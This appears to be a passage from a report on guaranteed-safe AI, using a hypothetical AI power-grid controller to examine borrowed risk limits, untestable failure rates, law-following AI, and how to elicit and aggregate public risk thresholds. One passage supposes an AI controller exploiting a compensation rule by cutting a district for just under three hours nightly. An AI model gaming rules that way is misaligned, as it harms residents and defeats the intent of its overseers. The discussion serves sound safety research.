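The formula also ignores how many people lose power in a shortage. A controller that blacked out the whole region for two hours would stay within the limit despite causing two million person-hours without power, while one that cut off 10,000 people for four hours would exceed it after causing only 40,000. Australia avoids this problem by limiting the energy that people go without to 0.002 per cent of a year's demand, equivalent to everyone losing power for about ten minutes. But both limits are averages, so they still permit terrible years. A 1 per cent chance each year of 300 hours of shortage reaches the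 British limit, just as three hours every year would.

The standard's largest omission is that it doesn't specify who loses power. Suppose that each hour of shortage requires the controller to cut off 5 per cent of the region. It could share the cuts equally, so that everyone loses nine minutes a year, or it could cut off the same 50,000 people for three hours every year. Both policies meet the standard, even if all 2,000 equipment users are among the 50,000. The price behind the limit gives them no special protection either, because at £17 per kilowatt-hour, an hour of electricity for a ventilator that draws 100 watts is worth only £1.70.

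An official emergency code fills part of this gap in Britain. In a severe shortage, network companies rotate cuts among blocks of customers, usually for three hours at a time, and spare certain essential sites. They don't spare homes with medical equipment, because they switch off whole sections of the network at once. A controller that could disconnect individual homes would remove that excuse, and somebody would have to add a line such as:

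hours without power for person i ≤ h, for every equipment user i

The standard gives no value for h. The value might reasonably depend on how long the person's battery lasts, but then the controller would need the medical data that some residents want to keep private.

Rules for running a power grid minute to minute are easier to adopt. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators already work under explicit limits. Supply must equal demand, flows must stay within equipment capacity, and the system must remain stable after any failure in a defined class. These limits are already close to the inequalities that a verifier needs, and they apply at every moment rather than on average. However, they don't determine which residents to disconnect when protecting the grid requires cutting someone's power.

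### The advantages of an established limit

A company that adopts a published limit is less likely to be suspected of choosing one to suit its own results. Inspectors know how to check compliance, and insurers and courts know what counts as a breach. Behrens and Özcan note that nuclear operators have to prove that they meet their regulator's limits. Guaranteed-safe AI needs the same division of labour, in which a public body sets the limit, ε, and the developer proves that its system meets it.

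Accepting a risk limit in one industry doesn't mean agreeing to it in another. Airline passengers can see that flying is very safe and can usually choose not to fly, but people who rely on a power grid can't easily switch to another one. No one asked passengers about the 100 kinds of failure either, so even the aviation limit gets its authority more from its safety record than from public consent.

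### Faults outside the calculation

The very low figures for cars and industrial control cover only random hardware failures. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, distinguishes these from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or manufacture, such as designing a car with square wheels. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both leave systematic faults out of the failure-rate calculation, so a badly designed car could still have a very low failure rate. Both standards instead include rules about how engineers should work, which are meant to prevent systematic faults.

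Most of what people fear from AI systems can happen when no hardware has failed. For example, a self-driving car may have perfect cameras and computers but software that doesn't recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair. The part of ISO 26262 that contains the failure rates excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases but sets no rate for them.

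The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a body of European aviation regulators, considered it infeasible to estimate how many errors remain in software after testing. It therefore did not apply its probability method to software and relied on controls over how programmers develop it. People who cite aviation to justify a limit of one failure in a billion hours for an AI controller are asking for more than these regulators required of software.

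Formal proof is an improvement here because it can rule out design errors that no failure rate covers, provided that the specification describes them. But it can't make up for the narrow range of harms the standards cover. ISO (2011) leaves out fire, smoke, electric shock and toxicity unless a malfunction in the electronics directly causes them. The collective and individual launch limits cover casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast, and leave other hazards to case-by-case decisions. The FAA's guidance classes mere inconvenience to passengers as having no safety effect and sets no limit on it. A grid controller that met equivalents of all these rules could still violate privacy by publishing people's medical records.

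### Failures too rare to find by testing

If a system runs for T hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. To show a rate below one in a billion per hour, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the test would take 34 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used calculations of this kind in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993). They also considered the usual workaround of combining parts. If two independent devices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. But programs may not fail independently. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 students separately wrote the same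 program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not establish independence by experiment either, because that would also require observing extremely rare events. Copies of a single AI system are even less independent, because they share all their design errors.

In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a long run without failures should lead people to expect. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is:

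Pr(no failure in the next x hours) = T / (T + x)

A controller that has run for ten years without a failure has, on that evidence alone, only an even chance of lasting another ten. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, could raise this chance, but not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

A proof avoids this problem for the software, which explains much of the appeal of guaranteed-safe AI, but someone still has to show that the world model is wrong less often than the limit allows. Some parts of the model, such as the battery failure rate, are easy to test. The batteries of 2,000 equipment users run for a combined 17.5 million hours a year, so a year without a failure would show a rate below about one in six million per hour. The model's predictions of how a region will fare in a storm can't be tested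 this way, because there aren't 2,000 identical regions to observe in the same storm.

A limit that nobody can check may encourage people to invent evidence. Zamalloa-Chion believes many people are far too comfortable with the risk of extinction from AI, but doesn't want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities".

Aviation and launch regulators also have rules that don't require anyone to know a tiny probability. The FAA requires that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is. The launch rules limit the casualties to expect if a rocket does go wrong. Unless the operator can abort the flight or has demonstrated enough reliability, a foreseeable failure must cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties, regardless of how unlikely the failure is. A grid specification could copy this form:

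E[deaths | the controller fails] ≤ k

Engineers could meet such a limit by installing relays that block dangerous commands, or by giving each controller fewer districts to run. Someone would have to choose k and decide which failures are foreseeable, but they would not need to know how often the controller fails. For AI systems, this rule seems more worth borrowing than the one-in-a-billion figure.

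### Human operators and slow change

Many existing limits assume that a trained person will step in. Under the FAA's guidance, a "major" failure, which adds significantly to the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope, may happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it classed unwanted activation of a system called MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two aircraft caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could not recover, and 346 people died. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise that manufacturers must document pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

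An existing safety standard may assume that human operators will correct faults, but a grid controller that reacts within a second leaves them no time to do so. If a standard permits some faults because operators catch 99 out of 100, the same fault rate without operators will cause 100 times as much harm. The law may also require people to stay involved. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) cites the human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act as a reason for building expert checks into AI tools for grid planning. But an expert's review of a plan is too slow to replace operators who correct faults as they happen.

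Standards also assume that machines change slowly. A manufacturer that modifies an aircraft, even slightly, must at least assess how the change affects the safety analysis. An AI developer who retrained a controller every few weeks would have to repeat the assessment each time, and the old version's record would be weak evidence about the new version.

### Rules for automated driving

Most of the danger from self-driving cars lies in how the software drives, so regulators have to assess the driving as well as the hardware. They mainly compare the car with a good human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One of the regulation's models for deciding what is preventable when another car cuts in is based on a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another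 0.75 seconds to start braking. Under this model, a crash that such a driver couldn't avoid counts as unpreventable, so the automated car isn't required to avoid it.

This standard is already close to a formal harm predicate, and its baseline is a hypothetical person whose abilities the regulators chose. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the government to define that level of safety.

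The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on current accident data. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. Mobileye's researchers, who wanted driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, proposed one death per billion hours. They calculated that proving this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that engineers would have to repeat the test for every new version of the software. The Commission's limit is a hundred times more lenient but much easier to check. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving eight hours a day without causing a death, could demonstrate it in about a year, but regulators would have to allow the cars on the road before they had that evidence.

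The newest international rules rely less on a single number. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a global regulation on automated driving. It requires manufacturers to make a structured case that the car is safe, show that they manage safety properly throughout the car's life, and keep reporting on how it performs in service. This continuing supervision suits systems that change often, but it doesn't give a verifier a value for ε.

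Ammann's programme at ARIA could have supplied evidence about which limits work for AI controllers in practice. In its call for application teams, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to work in safety-critical fields, and planned a second phase worth £8.4 million. According to the programme's web page, one team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically and identified promising uses for AI. These findings cover what the industry needs but don't include a tolerable probability that patients go without a drug. ARIA let the first projects finish but cancelled the second phase, and has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The programme has therefore produced little evidence so far about borrowed limits in driving, energy or medicine.

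### Law as a specification

Engineering standards set precise limits on a few kinds of harm. Law covers far more, but it seldom specifies an acceptable probability of harm. For example, data-protection law restricts what a grid company may do with readings from medical devices, and discrimination law may apply if the grid's controller repeatedly cuts off power to the same ethnic group.

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for but would refuse to break the law for them, unlike an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes on its master's orders. The paper also proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents,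 since most laws apply only to people and organisations.

One attraction of the proposal is that laws have democratic authority. People who disagree deeply about values still have accepted ways of making laws, and they can vote to change a law or challenge it in court. An AI company that writes its own definition of harm has no comparable mandate.

Turning laws into formulas is difficult because many of them are deliberately vague. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. "Reasonable care", which the law expects of a grid company, is vaguer still. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that nobody needs to translate laws into code, since language models can already read them and reason about them. This is a good answer for an agent that checks its own conduct, but it suits guaranteed-safe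 AI poorly because a verifier could prove only that the controller complies with a language model's interpretation of the law. That puts the specification near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

A specification could instead refer to the courts:

Pr(a court would find the action unlawful) ≤ ε

This idea has a precedent in the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". If law is a prediction, disagreement among lawyers can be expressed as a probability, which a cautious controller can take into account. But these predictions are least reliable in new situations, and courts have little experience of judging which district an AI system should black out. Using a probability also again requires a limit ε, which no statute provides.

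Legislators also expect people to apply rules with judgment. British drivers may not normally cross a solid white line in the middle of the road, but they may do so to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle travelling at 10 miles an hour or less. Police officers and juries can be lenient in cases that the exceptions don't cover. Because a verifier has no such discretion, a law that it enforces may be harsher than the legislators intended.

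Some laws should be disobeyed. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, punished people who helped others escape from slavery, so an AI system that obeyed every law would have refused to help anyone escape. Limiting the proposal to core laws makes such cases rarer, but somebody must then decide which laws are core. The argument from democratic authority fails in a dictatorship, where an obedient AI system would serve the government more reliably than any human official.

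Other limits are not yet in law. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries got their safety limits only after a conspicuous disaster. The United States passed a dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. AI systems may also find gaps in existing laws that human companies have had little reason to exploit. British households can claim compensation for repeated power cuts if they have at least four in a year that each last three hours or more. An AI controller could cut off the same district for two hours and 59 minutes every evening without triggering a payment under that rule.

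## Asking affected people what they accept

No statute or engineering standard sets how many hours someone who relies on electrical equipment may go without power, or how much risk of a regional blackout is acceptable to avoid cutting them off. A grid company that needs those numbers could ask the residents. ARIA budgeted for this kind of work early in its programme. However, people's answers depend heavily on who asks them, how and when.

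### ARIA's call and the six teams

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million to two to six teams of economists, lawyers and social scientists for up to 18 months' work. It wanted ways for a representative group to deliberate about specifications and risk thresholds, bargaining methods for people whose goals cannot be reconciled, and procedures for governing the finished systems and the organisations that build them. The teams had to produce something others could use, such as an algorithm or a set of bylaws. A second phase, worth £1 million, would study the effects on society, and ARIA expected to invite bids for it around late 2026.

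ARIA chose six teams:

| Lead | Organisation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Brill | University of Warwick | Combining people's safety preferences |
| Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation | Deliberation about specifications |
| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute | Better formal models of society |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | Law-following AI |
| Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations | Governance of AI research organisations |
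| Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German security institute | Checking AI safety without exposing private data |

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's team, bears directly on risk. It proposes voting rules for deciding which options a society consents to, based on each person's report of how much they value every option and which ones they would accept. The researchers tried the rules on five existing or artificial data sets, none of which came from asking people what probability of harm they would accept. One covered 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys. The researchers inferred these people's consent instead of asking for it, counting a possible recipient as acceptable to someone whenever that person's priorities gave the recipient a positive score.

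Ovadya's project comes closest to asking affected people directly. According to the foundation's web page *Adoption*, the project designs and coordinates deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications. The foundation has published no results from such a process. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 position paper by Edelman, Lowe, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, argues for richer models of human values than lists of preferences. O'Keefe co-wrote the 2025 article on law-following AI.

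ARIA had hoped that the organisation receiving its £18 million machine-learning grant would write some of the teams' procedures into its bylaws, but it cancelled the grant when it changed its plans in November 2025. As for the second phase, the only call open on ARIA's *Funded projects* page in September 2026 was for cybersecurity.

### Surveys

The cheapest way to find out what people accept is a survey, and the best-developed surveys of acceptable machine risk concern cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people traffic scenarios with different frequencies of accidents. Some scenarios involved self-driving cars and others human drivers, and each person said whether the risk was acceptable. The researchers then fitted a line for each kind of car:

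share who accept = a − b × log(risk)

Comparing the two lines shows that a self-driving car must be four to five times safer than a human-driven one for the same share of people to accept it. But for half of the respondents to find the risk acceptable outright, self-driving cars would have to be about a hundred times safer than today's traffic. A regulator could use the same data to defend either figure, depending on which test it chose.

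In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent again found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, this time in both China and South Korea. When the two kinds of car were described as equally safe, people still accepted the self-driving one less readily, and lower trust explained the difference. If that holds for electricity, residents might accept a blackout risk from a grid company they trust but refuse the same risk from another, so a threshold found by survey may no longer apply if the grid changes owner.

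Willingness-to-pay surveys put the question in money. Britain's official value for preventing a road death rests largely on interviews with 167 people in the 1990s. Because people find it hard to price a tiny reduction in risk, the interviewers split the task in two. They first asked what people would pay to avoid a certain, fairly minor injury. Then they asked people to imagine that they already had the injury, and what risk of death they would run in a treatment that might cure it completely. In simplified form:

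value of preventing a death = payment to avoid the injury / acceptable risk of death

If someone would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury and would accept a 0.5 per cent risk to be rid of it, the implied value is £2 million. If they would accept a 1 per cent risk on another day, that value halves.

Recent surveys have asked about AI directly. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of 933 Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

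It is hard to get one threshold out of these answers. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at about 1 in 30 million. A 0.5 per cent risk is 150,000 times that, though people who back the delay may well consider 0.5 per cent too high. Noetel also compares yearly deaths, likening the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill roughly 600,000 people a year against aviation's 150. A respondent who wants AI to be "as safe as flying" hasn't chosen between risk per flight and deaths per year.

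It is also unclear how seriously people mean what they tell pollsters about extinction. In a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps these voters doubt that politicians can do anything about the risk, or perhaps "likely" means much less on a questionnaire than it would in a specification.

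### Assemblies, Polis and AI mediators

A citizens' assembly gives people time to think. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then select a group from the volunteers that resembles the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent recommended allowing abortion for any reason. In the referendum that followed, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the ban.

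The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that assemblies are slow and expensive. Only a few dozen people can take part in each one. A Deliberative Poll is somewhat larger and compares participants with a control group that did not deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, but not what probability of harm is acceptable.

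Thousands of people can take part in Polis, an online tool. They write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but can't reply to them, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map and sorts them into groups. It then ranks statements by their support across all the groups, roughly by multiplying together the share who agree in each group. On the grid, a statement with 90 per cent support among most residents and 10 per cent among equipment users would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One with 60 per cent support in both groups would rank higher, with a score of 0.36, even though fewer people agree with it overall.

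In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a language model, an experiment they called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, reworded the statements with enough support as instructions and trained a model on them. They trained a second model on principles Anthropic had written. The two lists overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the second model and did about as well at language, mathematics and being helpful.

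That shows that public input need not make a model worse, but finding out whether the model behaved as the participants wished would have required asking them again. The principles were also broad instructions of the kind a language model can interpret, whereas a verifier needs a harm predicate and a numerical limit on risk.

In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute recruited 500 Americans to collect their reasons, rather than their opinions, on three divisive situations, including one in which a girl asks a chatbot for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what a reply should take into account and summarised the answer on a "values card". Participants then read short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Each "yes" added an arrow between the two cards, forming a "moral graph" in which the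 values that participants considered wisest received the most arrows.

About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. Both figures measure satisfaction with the procedure. A more interesting result for the grid is that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top although nobody had labelled those people experts. A carer's card about checking who can't leave their home might rise too.

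Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to write statements that a whole group can endorse. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One language model drafts several group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the machine uses these predictions to select one. Members then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, published in 2024, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

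People can agree on a statement without agreeing on a specification. Every resident might endorse "the grid should give special protection to people who depend on medical equipment", while one means a limit of half an hour without power and another means a phone call before the cut. A mediator rewarded for finding acceptable wording has some reason to leave that difference unresolved, but writing a harm predicate requires resolving it.

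### Why the answers are unreliable

Paul Slovic's article "Perception of Risk" (1987) compared how different groups ranked the risk of 30 hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked non-nuclear electric power ninth, while the two lay groups ranked it eighteenth and nineteenth. The experts' rankings followed expected deaths quite closely, whereas lay people's followed how dreaded and how unfamiliar the hazards were. Dreaded hazards are those that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, and unfamiliar ones are new or hard to observe.

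An AI grid controller probably has more of both qualities than a control room full of engineers, so residents may refuse it even at a death rate they already tolerate. Slovic thought lay people's judgments reflected legitimate concerns that experts' counts of deaths leave out, rather than simple ignorance. If the residents' only aim is to save lives, dread will mislead them. But if they object to being at the mercy of a machine, a regulator who corrected their answers for dread would also remove that objection.

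People's fear also depends on which harm they are asked about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), co-written by the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children moved people most, and existential risk moved them least in every demographic group.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because people barely distinguish between them. In "Making Low Probabilities Useful" (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judged a chemical plant about equally dangerous whether its yearly chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. If a regulator asks residents to choose one of those probabilities as a limit, their answers may contain almost no information.

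The wording of a question can reverse people's choices. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described a programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described it as certain to let 400 die, only 22 per cent preferred it. A question about a storm could likewise describe the same outcome as keeping the power on for 900,000 people or cutting it off for 100,000.

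The answers a survey offers also affect the results. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,010 Australians, few of whom had heard of the country's plans for AI. Most preferred a "balanced" approach to regulation, but when offered only minimal or strict rules, 69 per cent chose the strict ones. The way people enter their answers can also have an effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans on the probability that AI would cause extinction or something close to it. People gave substantially lower figures when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1 per cent", than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

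AI Impacts also showed people arguments that AI is dangerous. When counterarguments were printed underneath, 21 people lowered their probability estimates and 7 raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. As a control, AI Impacts included a prediction that AI would contribute to music production, and people found it about as compelling as the arguments about danger. These were small, casual polls, but they suggest that many people have no settled probability for a survey to measure.

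Moral preferences are less fragile, but they still change. Kyle Boerstler and co-authors tested them in "On the Stability of Moral Preferences" (2024) by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They asked each person the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. People can also contradict themselves within one questionnaire. Dong and colleagues had to adjust their rules for two of their data sets because some people had rated an option they rejected above one they accepted.

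### Deliberation, repetition and concrete cases

Defenders of elicitation reply that these faults are specific to quick questionnaires. People who spend several weekends on a question can notice that two wordings describe the same choice, and can ask what 1 in a million means. Deliberation changes minds, but not always for the better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 per cent, and newcomers to the subject moved most. AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023. The audience had chosen to come, so its high starting point is unsurprising, but one evening raised its estimate by four times the researchers' median. An assembly has the same weakness if one side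 selects the speakers. A control group can show that opinions changed, but a second assembly is needed to find out whether different speakers would have changed them differently.

Concrete cases help people judge small probabilities. Kunreuther and co-authors found that people could tell the chemical plants apart once they had detailed comparisons with familiar dangers, such as car accidents. Cases also spare people from inventing numbers. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) starts from the observation that people in real approval processes only have to say whether a proposal is acceptable, without assigning a value to every possible outcome.

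An interviewer can find a resident's weights this way. On the first stormy evening, the break-even weight for an equipment user's hour was about 1,000, so a resident who would cut off the district gives that hour a weight below 1,000. The interviewer can then change the storm so that the break-even weight is about 300, ask again, and keep adjusting it after each answer. If the weight lies somewhere between 100 and 10,000, four answers narrow it to a range whose top is only a third above its bottom.

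Unstable answers quickly make this method unreliable. If each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being one the resident wouldn't normally give, the chance of at least one such slip in four answers is 48 per cent, and an early slip puts all the later questions in the wrong part of the range. Asking each question in three separate sessions and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of a slip to 6 per cent per question, and the chance of at least one slip in four questions to 22 per cent.

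That calculation assumes that residents have a settled view and sometimes misreport it. But Boerstler and co-authors found that people wavered most over hard decisions, which could instead mean that some people are torn. Averaging their answers would produce a precise weight that they don't hold. Recording a range of weights for them would be more honest, and a specification can use a range.

Affected people's answers may be imperfect, but the alternative is usually a number that somebody else has chosen. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that because society has never agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, people who promote the technology have been able to substitute their own lower standards. On that view, even a wide range of weights from residents who had time to think is worth having.

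### Who counts as affected

Experts agree more about who shouldn't set thresholds for advanced AI than about who should. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Leaving thresholds to AI companies alone scored −1.43, and leaving them to governments alone scored −0.42. The experts preferred panels of stakeholders. But they were less keen on input from the general public than from academic institutions (a quarter of the respondents who gave their occupation were academics). They were also less keen on basing risk thresholds on people's preferences than on cost-benefit analysis.

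Most of the people who bear the risks of AI don't manage them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for reducing the risks.

A random sample can miss the people with the most to lose. Equipment users make up 0.2 per cent of the region's residents, so a survey of 1,000 residents would include two of them on average, and an assembly of 100 would have an 82 per cent chance of including none. Organisers who want to hear from them must recruit them deliberately, which gives them more than a proportional share of the places.

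There are good reasons to give equipment users more say. They know things that other residents don't, such as how long a battery really lasts and what it is like to wait for an ambulance during a blackout. They could also die in a blackout that would only inconvenience most other residents. The case for giving them the final word is weaker, because a general blackout would kill other people too, including some who don't yet know that they are vulnerable. Giving them extra places and a role in drafting the questions would use their knowledge without settling how much each vote should count.

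Choosing whom to ask is also circular. Robert Goodin pointed out in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that who is affected by a decision depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. He argued that the principle of including everyone affected, taken strictly, would give a say to almost everyone who might be affected by any possible decision. For a grid controller, a practical boundary could be everyone whose supply it can interrupt, plus people downstream of the reservoir. A language model used worldwide has no such boundary, yet the participants in Collective Constitutional AI and the moral graph were all American.

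Asking a wider range of people can change the answer. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people from 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for saving the young was clearly weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) counts Meta's Community Forums among the first steps towards democratic control of AI. The 2023 forum on AI chatbots involved about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, a wider range than most consultations cover, but it still left out most of the world.

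Future people can't answer, so somebody must speak for them. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to imagine living in 2060 and negotiate with others who spoke for the present. The method makes long-term consequences harder to ignore, but the people in 2060 may want things that the residents playing them didn't think of.

Animals raise the same difficulty. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* cites an argument by Lakshmi Venugopal and Shrishtee Bajpai that democratic representation should extend to other species. Surveys mostly measure what animals are worth to humans, and do it badly. In a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If residents answered a question about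 fish below the reservoir in the same way, they would pay little more to prevent damage to 30 kilometres of river than to three.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to ask for

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that much of this effort has the wrong target because preferences are a poor substitute for values. A preference for one plan over another doesn't show whether someone chose the plan out of fairness, fear or habit, and those reasons matter when circumstances change. People also construct many preferences on the spot, and some options may have no correct ranking. ARIA's call cites the paper among its warnings about existing methods.

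"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. People similarly expect a doctor or a judge to meet professional standards instead of doing whatever most patients or litigants would prefer. An AI controlling a power grid would then have duties like a good operator's, such as warning people before a power cut and never abandoning anyone who can't survive one.

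Better surveys can't solve the problem of people lowering their expectations under hardship, but a standard of care can help because it needn't follow their stated preferences. Amartya Sen observed that people who have long gone without may learn to want little. Equipment users who have put up with years of power cuts might tell an interviewer that a three-hour cut is tolerable, and a controller built on their preferences would treat it as acceptable.

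But residents who agree on the role can still disagree about how well the controller must perform it. "Never abandon anyone" would set a zero limit, which no available action could meet in a storm. To make the duty usable, the residents would have to settle how long a warning must be, which homes the controller must check and how often it may fail. That failure rate is a probability, and the residents would be no better at telling 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million than the people who read about the chemical plants.

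## Turning many people's judgments into one formal specification

When a consultation ends, the grid company has conflicting answers that a verifier can't yet use. Somebody has to combine them into one answer (aggregation) and write it as a formula (translation). Either step can distort what people said, even if everyone is honest and careful.

### Averaging risk thresholds

Suppose three equally large groups of residents say what yearly probability of a general blackout they would tolerate. One group says 1 in 1,000, another 1 in 100,000 and the strictest 1 in a million. Four ordinary rules give four different limits:

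| Rule | Calculation | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶) / 3 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,000 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 46,000 |
| Median | The middle answer | 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Minimum | The strictest answer | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |

The most lenient group's answer almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean, which would still be about 1 in 3,000 if the other two groups had demanded zero risk. The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, which seems fairer for such small numbers, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Taking the minimum lets the strictest group set the limit for everyone.

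Both means also reward people for exaggerating. Under the arithmetic mean, the lenient group can answer 3 in 1,000 and get almost exactly the 1 in 1,000 it wants. Under the geometric mean, the strictest group can get the 1 in a million it wants by answering 1 in 10 billion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case in which three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6. The third thinks it deserves 3 but says 0, which lowers the mean from 5 to 4. The median is 6 whether or not the third person lies.

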